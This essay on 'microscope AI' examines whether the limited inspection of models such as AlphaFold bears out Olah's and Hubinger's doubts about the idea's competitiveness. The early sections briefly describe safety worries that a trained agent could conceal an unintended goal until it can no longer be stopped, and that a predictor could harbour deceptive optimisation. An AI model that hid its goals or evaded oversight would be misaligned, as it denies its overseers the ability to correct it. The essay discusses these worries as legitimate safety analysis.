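# Prediction and understanding in scientific AI: what AlphaFold, GNoME and AI weather models show about microscope AI

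## Microscope AI and the doubts of 2019 and 2020

Microscope AI is a proposal to use machine learning to understand the world rather than to act in it. Engineers train a model to predict a body of data, researchers study the model's internals to find out what regularities it has learned, and people use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. Its best-known advocate is Chris Olah, who in 2019 led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the internal workings of neural networks. Later discussion draws on two early accounts by Evan Hubinger, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he wrote the second.

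Both men doubted that microscope AI could compete with other ways of using AI. Scientists have since taken up several powerful predictive models: AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins, GNoME for new crystalline materials, and a family of learned weather models. Their users mostly want the predictions, and few people have studied how the models work inside. Whether this confirms Olah and Hubinger's doubts, as it seems to, depends on which doubt is meant, because they had several.

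### The proposal

Hubinger (2020) describes microscope AI in two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Engineers first train a predictive model on data that somebody wants to understand, using transparency tools (methods for looking inside a model) to check that it performs no optimisation. Optimisation here means an internal search through possible actions or plans for the one that scores best against some objective. Researchers then study what the model has learned about the data with the same tools, and use what they find to guide human decisions. The second step rests on Olah's observation in a 2015 essay that working out how a network represents its data teaches a person at least as much about the data as about the network.

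*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah's usual example is Google Translate. People who type in a sentence and take the translation are using it as a black-box predictor, a model they want only for its outputs. To translate well, though, the network must have learned a good deal about how languages work, and an interface that gave a linguist access to all of that knowledge would let the same trained network serve as a microscope.

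Inspection is different from extraction. Inspection means examining a model's internal computations rather than checking its outputs, while extraction means gaining knowledge about the world. Inspection often yields knowledge only about the model. For example, a researcher might find that an image classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them, which is useful to whoever maintains the classifier but wouldn't teach a zoologist anything new.

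Microscope AI is appealing for safety because it leaves every action to people. Safety researchers worry a great deal about agents, AI systems that take actions towards a goal, because training could give an agent a goal its designers never intended, and a capable agent might hide that goal until nobody could stop it. According to Hubinger, Olah complained that the safety community seemed to have accepted that somebody has to build agents, even though no universal law requires it.

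Hubinger did not think this settled the safety question. A good enough model of the world can answer questions such as "what would be the best action for this agent in this situation?", and it probably cannot do so without running some of the search that microscope AI is meant to avoid. There may therefore be no clear line between modelling and optimising. Even if there is, interpretability tools have to detect that a model has crossed it before the model becomes able to hide this. He also discussed an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a predictor may contain deceptive optimisation in the theoretical limit of perfect prediction, though he thought practical systems might be fine. These concerns are about very capable general models and hardly apply to a weather model. For scientific predictors, the main open question is whether microscope AI is competitive.

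### Looking inside a network

Interpretability is the field that develops methods for inspecting models. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers (its activity) from the previous layer's list. Anyone who has the model can record all these numbers, but they are unlabeled. Olah compared the task to reverse compilation, which means recovering readable source code from a program's machine code. He expected the readable version of a big network to be gigantic, perhaps the size of the Linux kernel, yet faithful to the model and comprehensible. Hubinger also reports Olah's theory of how the difficulty changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read, somewhat better ones rely on confused concepts, and concepts then become crisper again up to about human-level performance. Past that point, Olah guessed that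 the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. This would be a problem for microscope AI, because the models most worth inspecting are those that have learned more than people know.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input. Olah's team found, for instance, that image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. In the simplest case, one unit, or neuron, stands for one property. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons. If h is the vector of a layer's activity and d is a feature's direction, with unit length, the dot product h·d measures how strongly the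 feature is present.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a researcher can read a given quantity from a model's internal activity. For example, to test whether a weather model tracks the strength of the jet stream, a researcher runs it on many past days, records the activity h of one layer each time, and fits a linear formula y ≈ w·h + b to the strengths y that meteorologists measured on those days. If the formula also works on days left out of the fitting, the layer carries the information. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activity and see whether the forecast changes. A more serious limit for extracting knowledge from a model is that a probe finds only what someone already thought to look for.

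A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round that problem. It is a second network, trained to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each activity vector h, it computes feature strengths fᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector as ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the dᵢ are the directions in the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with no fᵢ below zero. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Nobody specifies the features beforehand, so in principle an SAE can find one that science has no name for. A person still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and a dictionary can have millions of entries.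 Interpretability researchers only began using SAEs widely around 2023, so Olah and Hubinger were judging the prospects of extraction without them.

### Two criteria and four doubts

Hubinger graded all eleven of his proposals on competitiveness as well as safety, because doing nothing would be perfectly safe but help nobody. He split competitiveness into two criteria, and a proposal can meet one without meeting the other. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished product would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as fill the economic niches they have in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

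The doubt about training is whether extracting a model's knowledge would be competitive. Hubinger expected no great difficulty in training powerful predictors competitively, and took GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI had released in 2019, as a sign that teams could do it. He wrote that how competitive it would be to extract what those predictors had learned "remains to be seen", and would depend heavily on the state of the tools. People who cite him as having predicted that extraction would be uncompetitive overstate his confidence.

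The doubt about performance would remain even if researchers could read everything in a model without effort, because people with that knowledge might not do as well as an AI agent acting by itself. Hubinger called performance competitiveness perhaps the "biggest question mark" over microscope AI, because the proposal gives up agents and relies entirely on better human understanding.

He did say that microscope AI would not help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring a human to make them costs too much, and that it was unlikely to lead to fine motor control. Sorting millions of messages an hour, for example, requires a system that runs unattended, however well its owners understand messages. But he thought people might use what they learned from the microscope to build other, safe systems for such tasks.

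According to Hubinger, who stresses that the post gives his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He was mostly betting on other benefits of interpretability, chiefly catching a model's faults before anyone deploys it. He had not entirely given up hope for microscopes, because much better tools might make them competitive, or the machine-learning community might turn away from agents and towards understanding its own models. Hubinger adds a less drastic scenario, in which the tools are really good and the largest AI coalition is well ahead of the next. That coalition could keep using microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe.

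Evidence for one of these doubts is not necessarily evidence for the others. If an interpretability project took years and yielded little, that would support the doubt about how much work it takes to extract knowledge from a model. It would not show whether that knowledge would have been as useful as an agent.

Hubinger gave microscope AI a good chance in other uses. When a task requires a small number of high-quality decisions, keeping a human in the loop is fairly cheap, and improving that human's understanding might be enough. His examples were a chief executive's work and AI research. He thought the case was stronger still if customers or partners would pay extra for a human decision-maker, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate with one. Only some scientific work involves so few decisions. A laboratory chooses which disease mechanism to pursue once in several years, but may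 screen a million compounds while pursuing it.

### The argument from agents

Olah's pessimism came partly from an essay he cited and mostly agreed with, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace "tool AIs", systems that only return information and leave every action to people.

The economic reason is that the human becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if a human accounts for a fraction p of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/p times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm in which human oversight takes up half the time of each decision. Speeding up the rest can never make it more than twice as fast, which is a serious disadvantage in high-frequency trading. Human judgement may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people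 play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, wins came increasingly from the opposing human's mistakes, including mouse slips. People also mostly want results, just as they want directions only to get somewhere.

Gwern puts more weight on the claim that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute on a hard case, and which experiment to run next, and statisticians have long known that adaptive designs can beat fixed ones. A short proof also shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave as a tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it doesn't rule out that the two are equally good. Gwern also concedes that reinforcement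 learning, the trial-and-error training typical of agents, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Gwern's argument applies to microscope AI only indirectly, because the tools in the essay are black-box predictors, such as Google Maps giving a driver a route to follow. If a human who only has to read an answer already slows things down too much, one who must first extract the reasons from a network will presumably do worse. But the essay compares tools with agents. AlphaFold and the weather models are tools in Gwern's sense, and a scientist who uses AlphaFold's answers without studying its internals has chosen between two ways of using a predictor, not between a predictor and an agent.

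### Protein folding under another heading

Hubinger's paper discusses protein folding in its chapter on a proposal called STEM AI, not in the preceding chapter on microscope AI. Under this proposal, people would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. They would then use its solutions directly. The hope is that the system would be safe because it would have no model of human beings, which would make deceiving anyone much harder.

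Hubinger also had doubts about the performance of STEM AI, because a system confined to technical problems is so limited. But he thought that solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding, could bring economic gains that easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. He cited an article on the first AlphaFold as a sign of progress. He worried most that such a system would speed up technology without helping to make later AI systems safe.

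AlphaFold is not quite STEM AI, since nobody requires an inspection of what it represents internally before using it. Still, Hubinger expected the large benefits for proteins to come from a model's answers, and a reader who took both chapters seriously in 2020 would not have been surprised to see biologists use a folding model as a black box. His paper is dated 29 May 2020, six months before DeepMind presented the results of AlphaFold 2, the version that biologists widely adopted. GNoME and the successful weather models came later still.

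### The doubt restated in 2023

The doubts had grown stronger by August 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reviewed some twenty proposed benefits of interpretability, rejected most of them, and gave microscope AI its own section. He first cited Gwern's argument that the proposal runs against almost every economic incentive. He then claimed, as neither Olah nor Hubinger had, that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. He also wrote that learning new things from a network's weights alone is too hard.

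Segerie's main example was a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, in which researchers probed the network for concepts that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, already contained. In his reading, they gained no fundamentally new insight into chess. This is weak evidence against microscope AI, because a probe for known concepts is unlikely to find an unknown one. His stronger objection is that professional Go players learned from the programs that beat them, but did so by studying the programs' moves rather than the programs' internals.

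He also posed a dilemma about agency, which he called fuzzy. If a fact is already on the internet, a search will find it and nobody needs a microscope. If it exists nowhere, someone has to experiment or explore to get it, and a model that does so is an agent. That leaves facts that nobody has written down but that are implicit in the data, where passive training could find them. Segerie replied that these would be difficult to extract, and added that a model able to make deep discoveries without exploring would probably be capable enough to be dangerous.

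Scientific predictors belong in that last group, and his account describes them poorly. Human experimenters spent decades determining the protein structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold, so the exploration happened before training began. The model is very good at one task and poses no threat. Only the dilemma's point about extraction still applies to models of this kind.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the reply that got the most votes. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody, he argued, could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, and that a research direction can be judged only by arguments specific to it. Ngo was defending interpretability as a whole, and he gave no reason to think that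 extraction in particular will become easy. Another researcher, Abram Demski, made a simpler objection that does apply to extraction. He said that much of the critique amounts to calling existing work unimpressive, and that people can do better work.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Segerie's post, thought the most detailed kind of interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He roughly estimated that an adequate explanation of a trillion-parameter model would then run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He had in mind questions such as whether a language model is deceiving its makers. A biologist asking about one mechanism needs a far shorter explanation, and most scientific predictors are much smaller, so the figure is better read as the length of a complete explanation of a very large model.

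Segerie later reviewed his own post and put the chance that he had been right about microscope AI at 70 to 90 per cent. SAEs had worked better than he expected, but he objected that a reconstruction capturing only 65 per cent of the variance in a model's activity is a much poorer model. He made one amendment, to account for a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He still considered this work closer to a detailed study of behaviour than to a microscope, and he expected general-purpose AI systems to make it obsolete by teaching people the concepts directly.

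## What a choice of prediction over inspection can reveal

Users of AlphaFold and the learned weather models rarely inspect them. This may be because they don't need an explanation, or because they need one and have no practical way to get it, so the rarity of inspection isn't clear evidence against microscope AI. Statisticians and economists had studied the difference between predicting and explaining long before these models appeared.

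### When a prediction is enough

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) imagine two officials. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so he has to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, so she needs to know only how likely rain is, whatever its cause.

The same point in symbols: let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

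dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The term ∂π/∂X is what the action is worth at a given level of rain, so evaluating it requires a forecast of Y. The product after it is the effect the action has by changing the outcome, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X is zero because the dance is worth nothing in itself, so the decision depends only on whether dancing causes rain.

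Their real example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy it. They took the records of 98,090 American patients who had one of these operations in 2010 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for the elderly. They fitted a model with 3,305 variables to two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest. About 4 per cent of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. A doctor could use such a prediction to spare someone a useless operation without knowing what that person would die of. The economists left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have made the problem partly causal.

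Plenty of scientific work requires only good predictions. A storm warning helps people prepare for a storm they can't change, and a chemist choosing which of a thousand compounds to make first needs only a good ranking. But a researcher who wants to stop a disease has to know what an intervention would do, and a model trained only on cases where no one intervened may get that wrong. Some scientists also want to understand a thing for its own sake, and no forecast, however accurate, will satisfy them.

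A more accurate model may also be harder to understand. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among people who analyse data. Most, including by his estimate 98 per cent of statisticians, assume a formula for how the data were produced and estimate its parameters. The rest treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman had worked as a consultant for thirteen years and belonged to this second group. He gave a single decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, in which a hundred or so trees vote, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why. If scientists follow that advice, they will at first use a new kind of model only for its predictions, even in fields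 where they later learn a great deal from inspecting it.

An accurate model need not be a true one, however. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Prediction error comes from noise, which no model can remove, from bias, which comes from giving the model the wrong form, and from variance, which comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to keep bias low, while a forecaster tries to keep the total error low and will accept some bias to reduce variance. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with two variables, whose estimated effects are 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. The second estimate is so uncertain that a good forecaster would shrink it, perhaps to zero. If it were set to zero, anyone who inspected the model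 would conclude that the variable has no effect, when it may have a large one.

In linear regression, leaving out a real cause improves the predictions exactly when σ² > β²S, where σ² is the variance of the noise, β is the true size of the effect, and S is the total squared variation in the omitted variable that the other variables can't account for. S grows with every observation, so a large enough data set removes this particular reason for preferring a false model. Few scientific predictors are linear regressions, and many have abundant data. Still, the result shows that accuracy alone doesn't prove a model contains the true mechanism. Breiman gave a related warning that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Several models may fit the same data about equally well but give different pictures of nature, and a researcher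 who inspects only one won't discover this.

### What adoption can reveal

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, given the options and prices they faced, and call this revealed preference. If a shopper buys pears when apples cost the same, she presumably prefers pears. The inference depends on both options being available and on the chooser knowing the prices and receiving the benefit. A shopper buying for a neighbour, in a shop that has run out of apples, reveals little about her own taste. When scientists choose prediction over inspection, none of these three conditions is fully met.

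Anyone can get a prediction from a released model, often through a web page, but nobody offers extraction in that form. Extraction requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), people who know both interpretability and the subject, and a method that works on that kind of model. Many biologists who appear to have chosen predictions had only that option. Using predictions also doesn't rule out inspection, since a laboratory that uses them this year may inspect the model next year.

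A user also knows what a prediction costs, which is usually little because the developer has already paid for the training. Nobody knows what an extraction project will cost, or whether it will succeed, until somebody tries, so a laboratory that decides against one is guessing about both.

A prediction mostly helps whoever asked for it, whereas a published mechanism helps everyone in the field, including rivals who contributed nothing to finding it. Scientists get some reward through credit for their discoveries. A company can gain more by keeping its finding secret, but then outsiders never learn that it inspected anything.

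An example with invented numbers, in thousands of dollars, shows how much these conditions matter. A laboratory has staff for one project this year. If it uses a model to make predictions about its own proteins, it gets benefits worth 100 at a cost of 1, a gain of 99. An extraction project would cost C and succeed with probability p. Success would produce knowledge worth V to the world, and the laboratory would receive a share s of that value, so its expected gain is psV − C. In the top row of the table this is 400, which is more than 99, so the laboratory inspects. Each of the other rows changes one number.

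| Situation | V | p | s | C | Laboratory's expected gain | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection pays | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 100 | 400 | Inspect |
| The knowledge is worthless | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100 | −100 | Call the model |
| Extraction is too expensive | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 600 | −100 | Call the model |
| Extraction rarely works | 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 100 | −50 | Call the model |
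| Most of the benefit goes to others | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 100 | −50 | Call the model |

An observer who sees the laboratory calling the model can infer that psV − C is below 99, but not why. The laboratory calculates a loss of 100 whether the knowledge is worthless or expensive to extract. It calculates a loss of 50 whether extraction rarely works or mostly benefits other people, although in the second case the project would still be worth 400 to the world.

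Laboratories in these situations would respond differently to lower costs or a grant. If better tools cut the cost from 600 to 100, a laboratory that had found extraction too expensive would switch to inspection, but one for which the knowledge was worthless wouldn't switch however low the cost. A laboratory that would keep only a tenth of the benefit wouldn't switch even if extraction were free, because its expected gain would be 50, which is less than 99. A grant of 150 would persuade it. So an observer can learn more from what laboratories did after tools improved or grants appeared than from how many of them use predictions.

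### Understanding from outputs

In practice, people learn a good deal about the world from a model's outputs, which lowers the extra value of looking inside it. The example leaves this out and includes extraction as the only source of understanding.

Breiman compared two models on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard and readable method, misclassified 17.4 per cent of patients from 19 measurements, while a random forest misclassified 12.3 per cent. To find which measurements the forest's predictions depended on, he shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among patients not used to train each tree and recorded how much the errors increased. Two measurements stood out, and a model using either one alone misclassified 14.3 per cent. They were so closely correlated that each could replace the other, which explained why an earlier analysis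 that resampled the data 500 times had found no measurement that appeared reliably. A different pair had seemed most important in the logistic regression, but a model using only those two did worse than assuming that everyone survives. Breiman identified the measurements that predict death without reading any of the trees, but his method did not show what caused the deaths.

A black-box predictor can also help scientists judge a theory. Shmueli points out that a theory predicting almost as well as the best black box probably has little room to improve, while one that predicts much worse is missing something.

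Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a case of this kind from earthquake research. The best theoretical model of where aftershocks occur scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A neural network scored 0.85, so the theoretical model was clearly missing something. The researchers compared the network's maps of aftershock risk with maps of known physical quantities, which did not require looking inside the network. Three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. According to Duede, geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant.

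Duede, a philosopher, uses the case to revive an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which the scientist shows that it deserves belief. A hypothesis may come from anywhere, including a dream or an opaque network, because its justification comes from later tests. Duede's other case makes this especially clear, because the later test was a mathematical proof. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 25. By calculating how sensitive its errors were to each measurement, they narrowed the search to three. From these they built a quantity called the slope, made a conjecture, broke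 it with counterexamples, repaired it and proved that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

for every hyperbolic knot K, where σ is the signature, vol and inj are two geometric properties of the knot, and c is a constant. The proof doesn't mention the network.

The sensitivity calculation is closer to Breiman's shuffling than to microscope AI, though Duede considers the objection that it is a form of inspection. It runs through the network's internals but shows only how the results depend on each input. With more computation, the mathematicians could have found the same three measurements by trying combinations of inputs.

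Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a model's output as a finding in its own right, and gives protein folding as an example. Even then, a laboratory can take a predicted structure as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. The problem arises when people rely on predictions that nobody checks, because the only support for those predictions is the model's past accuracy.

Sullivan goes further in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is the main limit on the understanding people get from a network, rather than the network's opacity. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which a person can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated.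 The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city. Finding out whether they divided any actual city took evidence about why people move, which nobody could have got by studying the coins more closely.

She then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can learn from its answers. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, where the links are less certain. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its creators offered it as support for a theory about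 hormones before birth, though they acknowledged that many of the features it used, such as grooming, were cultural.

The comparison with Schelling has a weak point. Everyone knew which link to test in Schelling's model because he wrote the rule himself, but a network's rule comes from training, and a researcher who doesn't know whether the network relies on bone structure or on grooming can't tell which link needs evidence. Sullivan accepts that users need some high-level knowledge of what a model relies on, but she thinks saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer, can provide enough of it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that more transparency is required when errors would have worse consequences. So she gives inspection a role, but a smaller one than it has in microscope AI.

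Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the gap. A machine-learning model rests on a great deal of data, so its link to the world is fairly good, but nobody knows which causes produce the dependencies it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes such models as phenomenological, meaning that they describe what happens without saying what brings it about. For microscope AI, this means that if a model contains only dependencies, even perfect inspection will produce only a list of them, and people will still need experiments to find the causes. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, go further and argue that explanatory structure has to come from training, because nobody can simply extract it afterwards.

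The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised the opposite worry from Duede's in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They feared that scientists who rely on AI would produce more while understanding less, and wouldn't notice. Scientists might mistake a tool's accuracy for their own understanding of the subject. They might believe they were exploring every hypothesis when they were exploring only those that suit the tool. They might also treat the tool as free of any point of view. Messeri and Crockett argue largely from psychology and social science research on how people think and how science works. They give reasons to expect these illusions but don't measure how common they are among users of scientific models.

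Revealed preference is also unreliable if Messeri and Crockett are right, because a biologist who wrongly believes she understands a protein won't seek an explanation of it, whatever that explanation is worth. Inspection doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a plausible label on a feature can give the same false confidence as a good prediction. Duede's answer to both problems is to test the idea in a way that doesn't depend on the model, as was done with the knot theorem. A scientist who stops at the prediction hasn't run such a test.

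### What would confirm each doubt

The early doubts about microscope AI were that extracting knowledge from a model would cost too much, that people with better understanding would still perform worse than an AI agent, that it wouldn't help when there were too many decisions for people to make, and that it was unlikely to lead to fine motor control.

User numbers can't confirm the doubt about extraction, because a laboratory might call the model for any of the reasons in the table. A deployment record could confirm it if it came from organisations that had the weights, the skills and the money, stood to gain from the results, and still found inspection not worth the effort. Controlled tests, where the experimenters already know the true mechanism, would have to show that accurate models often lack it. That would be worse than Hubinger expected, because better tools can't extract what a model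 never learned. Interpretability studies would have to show that a lot of work produced few facts new to science. Recovering known facts is a necessary step, but it shows only that the method works. Case reports of real discoveries count against the doubt, though how much depends on how many attempts failed and whether someone could have made the same discovery from the model's outputs with less work.

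To confirm that people who understand a model's knowledge still achieve less than an agent, researchers would have to compare the two on the same task, using people who have learned from an inspected model. The number of AlphaFold users, however large, doesn't provide that comparison.

Deployment records are much better evidence about decisions that are too numerous for people to judge individually. They would have to show that people use models for that many decisions, and that the black box does better than systems people build from what they learned by inspection, a route Hubinger left open.

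Predicting a protein's shape, a crystal's stability or next week's weather involves no fine motor control, which is a matter for robotics, so the scientific record can't confirm or remove that doubt.

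## AlphaFold: who uses it and what they do with it

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. The user gives the program the order of the amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. AlphaFold compares this sequence with related ones from other organisms, because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution often sit close together in the folded protein. It then returns a position for each part of the chain and a confidence score, called the pLDDT, for each amino acid. The score runs from 0 to 100, and researchers often treat a prediction above 70 as good.

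AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape but not the steps by which the chain folds into it. It also usually gives a single default shape, although many proteins move, and some change shape when they bind to a drug or when the salt level around them changes. Predictions with high confidence scores can also be wrong. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), cites a comparison of about a hundred predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed very confidently were in the wrong position.

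### How many people use it

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures. It added 560,000 more that December, and in July 2022 it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, almost all that biologists knew of. Experimenters have determined the structures of about 130,000 different proteins since the early 1970s, and a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

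*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database of predictions by November 2025. This is DeepMind's own count, and it presumably includes people who used the database only once, to look up a single protein. DeepMind also reports that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

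That number appears to come from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) estimated it at about 218,000. Starting from three core papers on AlphaFold 2, they followed the chain of citations and counted 40,808 papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 639,458 further down the chain. To separate real use from passing mentions, they used software that classifies why one paper cites another. It had classified only about 36 per cent of the papers in the chain, so they extrapolated to the rest.

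They estimate that 68.1 per cent of the direct citers, or about 28,000 papers, used AlphaFold as a method. The other 190,000 or so papers used methods from papers that had built on AlphaFold, perhaps with other papers in between. The full report also gives a total of 269,900, which fits its paper counts better. The figure of 28,000 papers is more useful than either total for judging how many scientists work with AlphaFold's predictions.

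DeepMind supported this study. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge this in their summary report and state that the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods, the research and the editorial decisions. Hassabis and colleagues call the analysis independent. The news page for the Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* (2025) does too, but doesn't mention DeepMind's support. The report includes unflattering results, but DeepMind's announcement omits the finding that researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold got no significant increase in clinical citations. The announcement does include the finding that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold as a typical paper in structural biology, the study of protein shapes.

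The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) concludes from publications in top journals that AlphaFold helps researchers at lower-ranked universities. But Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and the citation gap between them and their less-cited colleagues grew.

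### A first guess for the experiment

Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold has put the people who measure protein structures out of work. Structural biologists submit their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the number of new structures has hardly changed since 2021. Leading journals publish these structures about as often as before.

Many experimenters use AlphaFold to help them measure protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the scattering pattern. Most then work out the structure from the pattern by molecular replacement, which means taking the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess and adjusting it until it fits the data. Before AlphaFold, the first guess had to come from an earlier experiment, so the method was hard to use on a protein unlike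 any already solved.

Hill and Stein sorted new crystal structures by how closely each protein resembled the nearest one already in the archive. Before AlphaFold's predictions came out, researchers used molecular replacement for a little under half of the proteins with no detectable relative. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points. Some researchers who used the method reported where their first guess at the structure came from. By early 2024, more than half of those working on a protein without a close relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 per cent of the others.

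An explanation of the prediction would add almost nothing for this purpose. A first guess only has to be close enough for the fitting to work, and crystallographers can tell from the X-ray data if it isn't. They can therefore ignore AlphaFold's internals without losing anything they need for the task, and their choice to do so isn't evidence of how hard it would be to extract knowledge from the model.

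Hill and Stein suggest that some structural biologists may still do experiments simply because they prefer the work they trained for. Experiments can also show things that AlphaFold 2 usually can't predict, such as the shape a protein takes when bound to a particular drug. Inspecting the network would help only if the network had learned about those other shapes during training.

### Do adopters produce more?

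Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to measure how scientists' output changes after they take up AlphaFold, using the records of 435,265 established researchers and 33,862 heads of laboratories. They matched scientists who had cited AlphaFold with scientists who hadn't but had similar locations, fields and publication histories. They then compared the change in output after a scientist first cited AlphaFold with the change over the same period for the matched scientists. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, such as one having more money throughout.

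Leaving out some controls, their model of researcher i's expected number of new structures in quarter t is

E[Yᵢₜ] = exp(αᵢ + γₜ + βAᵢₜ).

αᵢ stands for everything about the researcher that stays the same, γₜ for whatever affects all researchers in that quarter, and Aᵢₜ is 1 once the researcher has cited AlphaFold and 0 before. They estimated β at 0.374. Since e^0.374 is about 1.453, researchers who had cited AlphaFold submitted 45.3 per cent more structures than the model would otherwise predict.

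| Change associated with AlphaFold | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures submitted | +45.3% | +26.8% |
| Different proteins covered | +44.6% | +32.1% |
| First structures of a protein | +48.8% | +44.3% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |

Energetic scientists may both adopt new tools and submit more structures, whether or not the tools help. To check this, the study ran the same analysis on three other sets of highly cited advances: AI methods for predicting protein structure, non-AI methods for predicting it, and other recent techniques in structural biology. If energetic scientists explained the result, users of these advances should also submit more structures. For individual researchers, most of these advances showed no significant link with the number of structures submitted.

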